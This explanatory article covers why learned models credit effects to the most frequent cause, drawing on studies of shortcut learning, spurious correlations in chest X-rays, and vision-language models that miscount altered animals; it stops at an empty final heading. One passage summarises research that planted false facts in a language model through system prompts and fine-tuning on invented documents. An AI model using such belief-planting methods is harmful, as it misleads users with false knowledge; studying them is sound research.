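# Base-rate attributions in learned models and whether explaining the correct cause removes them

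## What a base-rate attribution is and when it is a mistake

A base-rate attribution is a judgement in which a learned model credits an effect to the cause that most often accompanied it in the training data. A model that learned from pictures of yellow bananas may well answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a blue one. A diagnostic program that learned from a population in which colds caused most coughs will tend to attribute a cough to a cold. "Base-rate attribution" is a working term, not an established one, and it does not imply that the judgement is wrong. Such judgements are often right, since a cough usually is caused by a cold. They are mistakes when the evidence in the case at hand favours another cause strongly enough to outweigh the difference in frequency.

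### Networks, training and prompts

The models in question are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. An input, such as the pixels of an X-ray, passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous list, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible answer. The lists in between are the network's activations, or internal representation.

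A training program sets a network's weights by running the network on examples with known answers and computing a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. It then shifts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the average loss. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) writes out this average and points out that no term in it records which feature of the input produced the answer. A rule based on the lungs and a rule based on a label in the corner of the X-ray have the same loss wherever they give the same answer, and networks tend to learn whichever rule is easier, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

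Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) took a network trained to classify ordinary photographs and trained it further on chest X-rays. A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and a vision-language model also accepts pictures. The prompt is the input a user gives the model at the time of use. It affects the activations for that run but not the weights, so a correction in the prompt lasts only as long as the prompt does. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore affects every later run.

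### Neighbouring terms

Clever Hans was a horse who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof at exhibitions in Germany in the early 1900s. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner, whose posture tensed as the taps neared the right number and relaxed when they reached it. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't.

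Machine-learning researchers borrowed the name "Clever Hans". In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) use "Clever Hans effect" for a network's reliance on spurious correlations. They complain that different communities study this failure under different names and mostly cite their own members.

Another name is "shortcut", which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.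 It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. An ordinary test set would not have exposed this, because it comes from the same source as the training images and all three rules pass it.

A spurious correlation is an association between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. It is a property of the data, not of the model. Definitions differ on whether the correlation can be perfect. Ye and colleagues require the cue to occur with more than one label, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues that a perfect correlation can still be spurious, because the task determines which features are relevant. Its main example is a set of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, most of them in front of matching scenery. The scenery is spurious if the task is to classify the bird, but relevant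 if the task is to classify the habitat, in which case the bird is spurious. This account suits base-rate attributions better. Training does the least to make a model learn anything else when a frequent cause accompanies the effect in every training case, so it would be odd for the definition to exclude that case.

A base-rate attribution is a single judgement, and it may be the best one available. It can come from sound statistical reasoning or from a shortcut, which is by definition a bad rule.

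### When the usual answer is right

Suppose cause A accounts for 95% of the cases of some effect and cause B for the other 5%. These are the priors, the probability of each cause before anyone looks at the case. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under B than under A. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, which *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (2013) sets out, the likelihood ratio multiplies the prior odds:

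$$\frac{P(B\mid E)}{P(A\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid B)}{P(E\mid A)}\times\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}$$

The prior odds of B are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, so B becomes the more probable answer only when the evidence is more than 19 times as likely under B as under A. Evidence 10 times as likely under B brings the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%, so A is still the right answer even though the evidence favors B. Evidence 40 times as likely under B brings the odds to 40 to 19, a probability of about 68%, and a model that answers A is making a mistake.

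Likelihood ratios from separate findings multiply if the findings are independent once the cause is fixed. If two findings are each five times more likely under B than under A, either one alone would leave A well ahead, but together they give a ratio of 25 and raise the probability of B to 57%. A model that compared each finding with the prior separately and dismissed it as too weak would get this case wrong.

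"Mistake" here refers to the judgement, not the outcome. At a ratio of 10, the answer A is false about one time in three, but none of those errors comes from faulty reasoning, so a tester who counts every wrong answer in cases where B was the cause will overcount mistakes. The figure of 19 assumes that the frequencies in the training data hold wherever the model is used, and that both kinds of error are equally harmful. If B is a dangerous disease, a doctor will test for it while it is still much less likely than A.

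Much of the evidence about current models comes from altered pictures, such as animals with a fifth leg. Answering "four" is a mistake, even though five-legged animals are very rare, because the question is about the picture. A clear picture of five legs is also almost impossible if the animal in it has four, so the very large likelihood ratio outweighs the low base rate.

### Three faults behind the same wrong answer

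When a model answers A at a ratio of 40, we can't tell from the answer alone what went wrong. The model's prior for A may be above the correct 95%. It may have the right prior but give the evidence too little weight. Or it may not have registered the evidence at all, in which case nothing in its activations distinguishes this case from an ordinary one.

Economists have a way of separating the weight on the prior from the weight on the evidence in people. It is a model that David Grether proposed in 1980 and that Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, fitted to their own experiment:

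$$\log(\text{posterior odds})=\alpha\,\log(\text{prior odds})+\beta\,\log(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

Bayes' rule is the case where α and β both equal 1. In the 95/5 example, with evidence favoring B by 40 to 1, it correctly gives B a probability of about 68%. A reasoner with α = 1.5 and β = 1 gives B about 33% and answers A. A reasoner with α = 1 and β = 0.6 also gives B about 33% and answers A.

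Changing one ingredient at a time distinguishes the two reasoners. Without the evidence, the reasoner with the overstrong prior gives A almost 99%, while the one that underweights evidence gives the correct 95%. If the evidence is kept but the two causes are equally common, the prior has no effect. The reasoner with the overstrong prior then correctly gives B 98%, while the one that underweights evidence gives B only 90%.

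People can give the wrong weight to both the prior and the evidence at once. Chan and colleagues showed people a grid of 100 black and white squares for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds. The proportions of black and white set the prior. They then gave people a hint of known reliability about one square. After the longer look, people put more weight on the prior and less on the hint.

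A mistaken base-rate attribution is the opposite of what psychologists call base-rate neglect, which means giving the prior too little weight. It more closely resembles the human error called conservatism, an under-reaction to new information. Language models seem to make this error too. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every model tested shifted its beliefs by less than Bayes' theorem requires, though larger models came closer. The paper does not establish why, but it suggests that its choice of evidence may be partly responsible, because the models assigned much lower probability to the evidence than to the categories being compared.

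If a model never registers the evidence, its answer stays the same however strong the evidence becomes. The same happens if the model registers the evidence but gives it no weight (β = 0). *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vision-language model that calls a red traffic light green. We can't tell from the answer whether the network failed to encode the red or encoded it but didn't use it.

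Testing this requires a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one fact from a model's activations. Veikherman and colleagues used probes on two open models of about seven billion weights each. They estimate that the activations carried the correct colour, material or shape in 84.4% of one model's errors and 70.0% of the other's. Their lower bounds, which allow for probe errors, are 77.5% and 61.0%. These figures cover errors of every kind, not only those in favour of the usual answer.

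Results on these narrower errors are less uniform. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), a probe on the image-processing part of a small model distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy. The complete model was right 49.71% of the time, no better than chance, and gave the familiar answer 99.43% of the time. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined counting questions on which two Qwen models had given the familiar number. A reliable probe on at least one middle layer put more than half its probability on the true number in 49.8% of these cases for the smaller model and 62.5% for the larger. That criterion is strict, but many cases failed it, and in some of them the evidence may really have been missing.

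A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it, as *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) notes. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) copied activations at one layer from a run on a normally coloured object into a run on the recoloured one. Depending on the model, 60 to 84% of the answers flipped from the colour in the picture to the usual colour, so the activations at that layer carried the colour and drove the answer.

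They also found that the models encoded the odd colour about as strongly before wrong answers as before right ones. The gap between the two colours' scores at the final layer did predict success. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues call this a failure of arbitration. The finding counts heavily against unregistered evidence as the explanation, at least for colours, but it doesn't show whether the prior is too strong or the evidence is underweighted, since either would shrink the gap.

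### Common causes and mere cues

Some frequently attributed causes are real and common. A common disease does produce the symptom, and a doctor who gave it no weight would misdiagnose most patients. Other attributed causes are only cues that don't cause the outcome. The standard example is the hospital's mark on an X-ray.

Zech and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 34.2% and 1.2% of the films, respectively, had a pneumonia label. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen film with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen film without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Ranking the films by hospital system alone scored 0.861. The network scored 0.931 on new films from the same two systems and 0.815 on films from a third system in Indiana.

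A controlled version makes the cause of that drop clearer. The researchers drew several sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and varied only how the pneumonia cases fell between the two:

| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

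The more strongly an X-ray's hospital of origin predicted pneumonia in the training data, the better the network scored on X-rays from the same hospitals and the worse it scored on X-rays from elsewhere. One visible clue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the field of view. Painting out the token would probably not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify its source.

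Knowing the hospital does help predict labels within this pool of patients, because patients at Mount Sinai were more likely to have a pneumonia label. Part of that difference came from how films were labeled, since Mount Sinai's labels also counted films on which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. But the network's task was to say whether a film shows pneumonia. The metal token that marks the hospital doesn't cause pneumonia, and its association with the disease holds only within the two hospital systems. For this task, the network should take into account how common the disease is and ignore the token.

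Some cues are harder to classify. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which often appear on X-rays showing a collapsed lung because doctors insert them to treat the condition once they have diagnosed it. A network that relies on the tube might do well at many hospitals and still miss emergency department patients who have not yet been treated.

A remedy should remove the influence of a mere cue entirely, but removing all the influence of a real but common cause would go too far and leave the model with base-rate neglect.

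### What "removed" could mean

Suppose a user tells a vision-language model that the token on a chest X-ray means nothing and that the lungs are clear, and the model changes its answer to "no pneumonia". The attribution is gone in the weakest sense, which requires only that the answer change. A model that merely copied the user's conclusion would also meet this requirement.

A stricter sense requires the model's reason for its answer to change. Confirming another sufficient cause should lower belief in the usual one, an effect known as explaining away, and from then on the answer should depend on the lungs. If someone swaps the token but leaves the lungs unchanged, the answer should not change. The remaining sense is durability, meaning that the model gets new films right in a new session without a reminder.

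In practice, a change can satisfy one of these senses but not another. A prompt might change the model's reason during one conversation but leave the model unchanged for the next user. Retraining might give lasting improvement on new films because the network has switched from relying on one hospital's mark to relying on another's. Testers therefore look at accuracy on the combination of cue and label that the model handles worst.

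Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how deep such changes go by planting false facts in a language model, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. With a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) written to be as convincing as possible, the model applied the false fact even in tasks that involved it only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. But the model often went back to what it had learned in training when the researchers told it to answer from first principles or had a second model argue with it over four turns.

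Fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted held up much better, except for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity. But planting a falsehood is harder than correcting one, since most of what the model has learned counts against the falsehood. A true correction may therefore be less shallow than the collapse of the prompted facts suggests.

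## How training makes a model favour the frequent cause

Suppose a network trains on 1,000 chest X-rays, half of which show pneumonia. In 980 of them, a metal token appears at the edge of the film if the patient has pneumonia and is absent if not. In the other 20, the reverse is true. The lungs show the correct diagnosis in all 1,000. A network that uses only the token is right on 98% of these films and about 98% of new films from the same source, but it is wrong on every film where the token and the lungs indicate different diagnoses.

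### How the loss falls

The usual loss for one film is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. An untrained network that gives both answers 50% has a loss of 0.693 on every film. If it learns to put a probability p on whichever answer the token points to, its average loss becomes

$$L(p)=-0.98\,\ln p-0.02\,\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at p = 0.98, where it equals 0.098. At that point, the token alone has reduced the loss by 86% without the network learning anything about lungs.

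All of the improvement comes from the 980 films, where the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.02, while on the 20 exceptions it rises to 3.91. Training continues in this direction because each film pulls on the weights in proportion to the network's error on it. At the start every film pulls with a strength of 0.5, so the 980 pull towards the token with a total strength of 490 and the 20 pull away with a total of 10. The pulls balance only at p = 0.98, where 980 errors of 0.02 and 20 errors of 0.98 both add up to 19.6.

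By then the 20 exceptions account for four-fifths of the remaining loss. The network can reduce that loss by learning to read the lungs, but a network with enough weights can also memorise the exceptions by linking the right answer to something peculiar to each film, such as a fold of clothing. Either way it reaches 100% accuracy in training. If it memorises, almost no error remains from which it could learn to read the lungs.

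### Memorising the exceptions

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, trained models on artificial data in which each input had a core feature that always matched the label and a cue that matched it 90% of the time. They scaled the cue up so that a model would learn it faster. In one version, they also added random numbers unique to each input. Without the random numbers, the model learned the cue first, then shifted to the core feature to fit the 10% of inputs where the cue didn't match the label, and did well on new exceptions of this kind. With the random numbers, it learned the cue, memorised the exceptions and failed on new ones.

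They also proved a version of this for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. As the number of examples grows, a model with no example-specific features to memorise comes to answer all new cases correctly, while one with enough of them follows the cue every time. On this account, a spurious cue by itself causes only temporary errors, which memorisation makes permanent.

A network might memorise 20 films instead of learning one rule about lungs because the rule could leave it with more to memorise. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, suggest that large networks tend towards solutions that require little memorising. Suppose the lungs are hard to read and the best rule based on them gets only 900 of the 1,000 films right. A network relying on the lungs would then have to memorise 100 films, compared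 with 20 if it relied on the token. In the researchers' artificial data, where the core feature was much noisier than the cue, larger models did worse on the minority. Increasing model size no longer hurt performance on the minority when they replaced the cue with noise, or when they made the groups equal in size.

They saw the same pattern in celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue was gender. Their smallest network had a 12.4% error rate on its worst group in training and 25.6% on new pictures. The widest networks made no errors in training but got more than 60% of the worst group wrong on new pictures.

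However, Sagawa and colleagues helped these networks by giving minority examples more weight in the loss. Under ordinary training, networks of every size did badly on the worst group. A network that can't memorise therefore won't necessarily learn the correct cause. A small network may keep making errors if there are few of them, so Bayat and colleagues' more hopeful case doesn't apply to photographs without some reweighting.

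You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for the memorised cases inside a network. They gave a standard image network ordinary training on Waterbirds, the set of bird photographs mentioned earlier:

| Group | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |
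| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Landbird on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |

For each group, they switched off up to three of the network's channels (groups of weights that detect one pattern across the picture), choosing those with the most effect on that group's loss. Training accuracy changed by as much as 12 percentage points in the minority groups and by at most about 2 in the majority groups. Accuracy on new minority pictures stayed fairly stable. This fits better with the channels holding information about particular training pictures than with the network classifying minority cases by such narrow margins that any damage would change the result.

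Memorisation can explain why the network did about 12 points worse on new pictures than on training pictures in the minority groups. But the network also got more than half of the landbirds on water wrong in training, which memorisation can't explain. Most of that group's errors came from relying on the scenery.

### Why an easy cue comes first

The lungs match the label in all 1,000 films and the token matches it in only 980, so frequency alone would favour the lungs. If both were equally easy to compute, the lungs would start with a net pull of 500 and the token with 480. The model favours the token because it is easier to compute, and Ye and colleagues note that this simplicity bias appears even when all the features predict the label equally well.

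A cue that occupies a single input is easy to learn because training pushes the weight on that input in the same direction from the first step. Learning is harder when the label depends on whether two inputs differ, a rule called exclusive-or, or XOR. Neither input alone predicts the label, which is positive half the time whichever value that input takes. No single weight gets a steady push until some unit in the network combines the two inputs in the right way, and a randomly initialized network has only faint traces of such combinations.

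In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that SGD favours the easy cue in a case of this kind. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual training procedure, which uses one small batch of examples at a time. Each input in their model is a list of d values, all either +1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two values differ. The third value is the cue, which matches the label except in a fraction λ of cases, and the rest are noise. Reading only the cue gives an accuracy of 1 − λ overall and zero on the minority of cases where the cue and label disagree.

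The network has one layer of hidden units and an output that adds them up. Each hidden unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Both layers train together, on fresh examples at every step.

Training begins with a very short phase in which the hidden units line up so that each one pushes the output in the direction of the cue. The weights on the cue then grow exponentially. The weights for XOR grow at a similar proportional rate, but the steady push that starts their growth is smaller by a factor of about √d, which is 100 if d is 10,000. By the end of this phase, the network gives the cue as its answer.

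Most of the training time is still to come. Up to constant factors, the weight w on the cue now changes at each step by

$$w^{(t+1)}-w^{(t)}\asymp\eta\,w^{(t)}\left(1-\lambda-\psi(\bar\gamma)\right)$$

Here η is the step size, and γ̄ measures how strongly the cue decides the answer. The function ψ turns γ̄ into a probability. Growth slows as that probability nears 1 − λ because of the same balance that stopped the X-ray network at 0.98.

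Meanwhile, the learning of XOR shrinks by a factor of about e^(−γ̄). The model already gets the majority cases right, so they barely change its weights. A hidden unit with a large weight on the cue also switches on and off with the cue. The first two inputs rarely affect whether the unit is active, so training has little chance to improve its weights on them.

The theorem covers about as much training as a network would need to learn XOR if there were no cue. After that much training, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows. The network never sees an example twice, so it has no chance to memorise any. The cue can therefore dominate for a long time without memorisation, even if memorisation makes its dominance last in Bayat and colleagues' data.

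The proof applies only if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer, so it does not cover a minority that stays at 2% regardless of input length. It also does not cover deeper networks, natural images or data with several cues.

For a minority of fixed size, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation for one hidden unit. The weight on the cue can overshoot its balance point and fall back, which weakens the suppression of XOR. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, several units picked up XOR after about 500 steps while others kept the cue. In the simplified calculation, the XOR weight grows at the rate

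$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This comes to 0.15 for a 2% minority and 0.41 for a 25% minority. So the correct rule still grows when exceptions are rare, but at little more than a third of the speed it reaches with a 25% minority.

Experiments in *Complexity Matters* (2024) support much of this. The network learned the core feature more slowly when the cue was simpler or its correlation stronger. Separate parts of the network learned the cue and the core feature, and the cue remained even after the network had fully learned the core feature. Last-layer retraining changes only how the final layer weighs existing features, so it depends on the network having learned the core feature in this way. But the network did not always learn the cue and the core feature one after the other, which is a problem for any remedy that stops training early to find cases where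 relying on the cue gives the wrong answer.

### Frequent pairs in language models

A language model's training text has no such labels, but some pairs of things appear together in it far more often than others. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked whether this frequency affects the form in which a model stores a relation. They studied 24 factual relations, such as that between a country and its largest city, in three open models. For each relation, they counted how often the subject and the answer appeared in the same stretch of pretraining text, the general text a model first learns from.

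Some relations have a very simple form inside a model. Take the relation between musicians and their instruments. If s is the model's internal representation of "Miles Davis" and o is the representation from which it produces "trumpet", then for a linear relation

$$o\approx Ws+b$$

where the same matrix W and shift b also work for other musicians. Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation. They then tested whether the formula describes something the model uses, by editing the representation of Miles Davis to make the model answer "guitar". The share of such edits that succeed is the relation's causality score.

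Across relations, the correlation between this score and the average number of co-occurrences was 0.82. The number of appearances of the subject alone or the answer alone predicted the score less well, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.59. Average scores rose above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred often enough:

| Model | Weights | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
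| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

Merullo and colleagues had copies of the OLMo models from different stages of training. In these models, a relation with enough co-occurrences was very likely to have a linear form even early in training, so when it reached the threshold made little difference. The smallest model needed the most exposure, but three models are too few to show that size has an effect.

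A model can also correctly recall facts that it doesn't store in this form. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the causality score for that relation was only 44% and the average pair had co-occurred about 21 times. Frequency seems to affect how uniformly a model handles a relation more than whether it can answer at all.

The study doesn't test whether a model gets from "banana" to "yellow" by a similarly direct route, or whether evidence of a blue banana has to compete with that route. Its questions contained no contrary evidence, and it left out looser associations, such as the one between pilots and men, which are closer to base-rate attributions than capital cities are. The result is also a correlation across relations, so something else about the frequent ones might make them easier to represent.

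### When people choose the rarer disease

People sometimes do the opposite and favour the rare cause. In a task that Medin and Edelson introduced in 1988, people learn about two diseases from a series of patients. One disease is usually three times as common as the other. All the patients share one symptom, such as a fever. Those with the common disease also have a headache, and those with the rare disease also have a rash.

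People then diagnose new patients without being told whether they are right. When a patient has only a fever, they mostly choose the common disease, which is an ordinary base-rate attribution. When a patient has a headache and a rash but no fever, they tend to choose the rare disease. Psychologists call this the inverse base-rate effect.

If the headache favours the common disease as much as the rash favours the rare one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of the common disease stays at its prior of 75%, so psychologists usually call choosing the rare disease irrational. But this symmetry is an assumption, since no patient in training had both symptoms. Someone who has seen only a few cases of the rare disease has less reason to be sure that it never causes a headache, which makes the two symptoms together somewhat better evidence for the rare disease.

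The standard explanation is that people learn the common disease first, because they see it more often, and come to associate fever with it. When a patient has a fever and a rash, they wrongly guess the common disease because of the fever. To avoid repeating the error, they shift their attention to the rash. They have no such reason to pay more attention to the headache, so when a patient has both a headache and a rash, they rely on the rash and diagnose the rare disease.

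Dome and Wills (2026), in *Errorless Irrationality*, removed the feedback on which this explanation depends. In their first experiment, people only read sentences that gave each patient's symptoms and disease together. On the critical combination, the 125 people in the analysis chose the rare disease 67% of the time. In the second experiment, people memorised groups of three shapes and later filled in a missing one, and 86 people chose the rarer shape 73% of the time. When shown only the shared feature, people in both experiments still chose the common option most of the time.

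One proposed explanation is a small network called OSCAR, which learns to reproduce a whole pattern, symptoms and disease together, and to complete it when part is missing. It learns without outside correction, because its error is the difference between its own reconstruction and the pattern it receives. The fever comes to activate both diseases, but the common one more strongly. OSCAR therefore gets the rare cases right only if the rash suppresses the common disease more than the headache suppresses the rare one. When the rash and headache appear together without the fever, the common disease is suppressed more, so OSCAR chooses the rare one.

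OSCAR is still a model of learning from error, and people reading the sentences may have made silent guesses. The experiments therefore show that the effect doesn't need outside correction, but leave open whether it needs error. On earlier data from the version with feedback, OSCAR only tied with an existing attention model on Dome and Wills's preferred measure, and that model did better on most conventional measures of fit. OSCAR's advantage is that it also works without feedback and reproduces where people look during the task. It does not yet explain why brain recordings show a stronger response to the rash alone than to the headache alone.

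How people receive the information also matters. Dome and Wills describe an earlier experiment by Johansen and colleagues in which people who read a list of individual cases still preferred the rare option, while those who read a prose summary of the frequencies followed the base rate.

Learners therefore don't always favour what is frequent. Frequency affects what they learn first, and the rarer cases then have to correct it. A feature that marks the rarer cases can end up with more influence than it would have had if both diseases were equally common. But every patient with the rare disease had a rash, which is as easy to notice as a headache. The 20 exceptional X-rays share no feature that is as easy to detect. Only the lungs explain them all, and if the lungs are hard for the network to interpret, it can memorise the X-rays one at a time instead.

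## Whether models keep the usual answer when the evidence contradicts it

Training may give a model a strong preference for the frequent cause, but strong evidence in a new case could still outweigh it. Altered pictures test this well because they clearly contradict the usual answer. For example, a tester can show a model a picture of a five-legged dog, ask in neutral wording how many legs the dog has, and see whether the model answers "four".

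### Animals with an extra leg

*Vision Language Models are Biased* tested this on five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers used an image generator to draw 91 familiar animals from the side and then add one leg to each, which produced 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They checked every picture by hand and kept only those that clearly showed the extra leg. The prompt was either "How many legs does this animal have?" or "Count the legs of this animal."

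The five models were right 2.12% of the time on pictures of altered animals, and Gemini and Sonnet got none right. All five scored 100% on unaltered pictures.

Six other tasks used the same design, making small changes to familiar things. The last column gives the share of all answers that matched the expected but wrong answer.

| Task | Correct | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legs of animals with one leg added | 2.12% | 94.14% |
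| Rows and columns of game boards with one added or removed | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Stripes, circles and other parts of car and shoe logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Stars or stripes of national flags with one added or removed | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Marks in the one odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Pieces in a chess starting position with one removed or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.87% | 49.05% |

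The average score over the seven tasks is 17.05%, but the illusion task inflates it. Its questions were yes/no, and about half of its pictures were unaltered, so a model that always gave the textbook answer would score about 50%. Without that task, the average is 11.4%.

The researchers invented the patterned grids, so no model could have remembered the right number from training. The number of marks per cell rose from the edge of the grid to the centre, except in one cell. When models miscounted that cell, they gave the number that the surrounding cells implied 56% of the time. Models therefore also prefer answers that fit a pattern they have only just seen, which the frequency of those answers in training can't explain.

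The pictures themselves were not hard to interpret. The researchers showed the animals to 78 people, each assigned a single viewing time for all the pictures. People who had a fifth of a second per picture counted the legs of altered animals correctly 50% of the time, and people who had two seconds were right 93.75% of the time.

The models also answered consistently, so they weren't guessing. When the researchers ran all the tasks five times on o4-mini and Sonnet, the two models gave their most common answer to each task in about 93% of runs. They reported an average confidence of 91%, although only 18% of their answers were correct.

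### Asking the model to look again

Telling models to rely on the picture helped very little. An instruction to set aside prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised average accuracy over the seven tasks from 17.05% to 18.92%. A follow-up request to double-check the answer raised it to 19.75%. On the animals, telling models to locate each leg and count the legs one by one raised accuracy from 2.12% to 2.80%.

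Examples worked better for one model than for the other. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini a normal animal and a five-legged one, both correctly labeled, before asking about a new animal. In a second version, they added to the labels that someone had verified the count. In a third, they also warned the model that the new animal had an unusual number of legs.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 correct | GPT-4.1 usual number | o4-mini correct | o4-mini usual number |
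|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 9.52% | 79.67% | 0.18% | 97.25% |
| Two labelled examples | 25.27% | 70.70% | 1.84% | 80.51% |
| Labels described as verified | 23.81% | 72.53% | 2.57% | 77.94% |
| Verified labels and a warning | 60.81% | 30.40% | 8.30% | 13.04% |

With the warning, o4-mini almost never gave the usual number, but about 79% of its answers were some other wrong number, so it treated the animal as unusual but miscounted. In some replies to the earlier prompts, it suggested that the examples might be mislabeled.

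GPT-4.1's seemingly more impressive improvement may not have come from counting. Three-quarters of the test animals were mammals with five legs, and the prompt included an example of a five-legged animal. The model could have ruled out the usual answer and copied "five" from the example.

Letting o4-mini crop and enlarge the pictures also made little difference on average, because it used these tools on only about 30% of the questions. On the largest pictures, its average score rose from 23.18% to 25.08%. It scored 52% when it used the tools, though it may have used them on easier questions, and it still scored only 8% on the animals.

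Much smaller models trained to mark the position of each object did far better on the animals. Moondream, with 2 billion weights, counted the legs correctly 74% of the time. Molmo, with 72 billion, scored 49% overall and 90% when it marked the legs before answering.

### Whether the models simply see poorly

A fifth leg is thin and easy to miss among the other four. A model with poor vision could miss it, count the other legs correctly and answer "four". Because every altered animal had exactly one extra leg, this error produces the same wrong answer as giving the usual number without counting.

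Some results count against this explanation. Tripling the width of the pictures raised average accuracy by less than three points, and Moondream's score shows that the pictures contain enough detail for a small model to count the legs. But a larger model might still process that detail badly. The small model in which a probe could tell four-legged from five-legged animals had trouble even with plain rectangles. It distinguished four from five only 65.52% of the time, although a probe on its image-processing part was right 99.42% of the time. Rectangles have no usual number, so this model also failed to use visual evidence when no familiar answer competed.

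Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, built a test that separates the two explanations better. It has 554 pairs of pictures, each made up of a normal picture and a version in which an image generator changed the number of some part. The pairs cover 379 subjects, from spiders to flags, and many change the count by more than one, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels.

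Each question offers the true number, the usual number and two others. If the true and usual numbers are more than one apart, one of the others lies about halfway between them. For the giraffe, the options would be one, three, five and six. A model that saw several heads but miscounted them would tend to choose three or six, while a model that relied on what it knows about giraffes would choose one.

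Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. They chose the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. The usual number therefore made up 77% of their errors, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the three wrong options at random.

People scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. These figures somewhat overstate how well a typical person would do, because each answer was the majority vote of 25 people. They had also passed a screening test that included altered pictures, so they knew such pictures might appear. Still, individuals in the earlier study did nearly as well after two seconds.

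The best evidence that the models weren't merely overlooking parts is that they gave the usual number more often when the generator had removed a part (64 to 67% of the time) than when it had added one or more (22 to 36%). Overlooking a leg could lead a model to count four when there are five, but not when there are three.

A weakness of this argument is that when a photograph shows only three of a dog's legs, the fourth may be hidden behind another. The question asks how many legs the dog has, so "four" could sometimes be a sensible inference. Alzahrani and colleagues limited this problem by checking that the edited area was fully visible, and the people in their study rarely made this inference.

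Poor counting explains some of the errors. Accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when the right answer was two, but 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy did not decline this way on the normal pictures, where a model can give the right number without counting.

Question format also matters. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes/no questions because vision-language models tend to answer "yes". This tendency may have lowered the scores on two tests in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, since "yes" was always the wrong answer on both. The five models were right only 25% of the time when asked whether a five-legged animal had four legs, or similar questions about other altered subjects. When shown the normal and altered animals side by side and asked whether the two had the same number of legs, they correctly answered "no" in 12% of cases. Random guessing would have scored 50% on both tests.

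### Tests on the marked region

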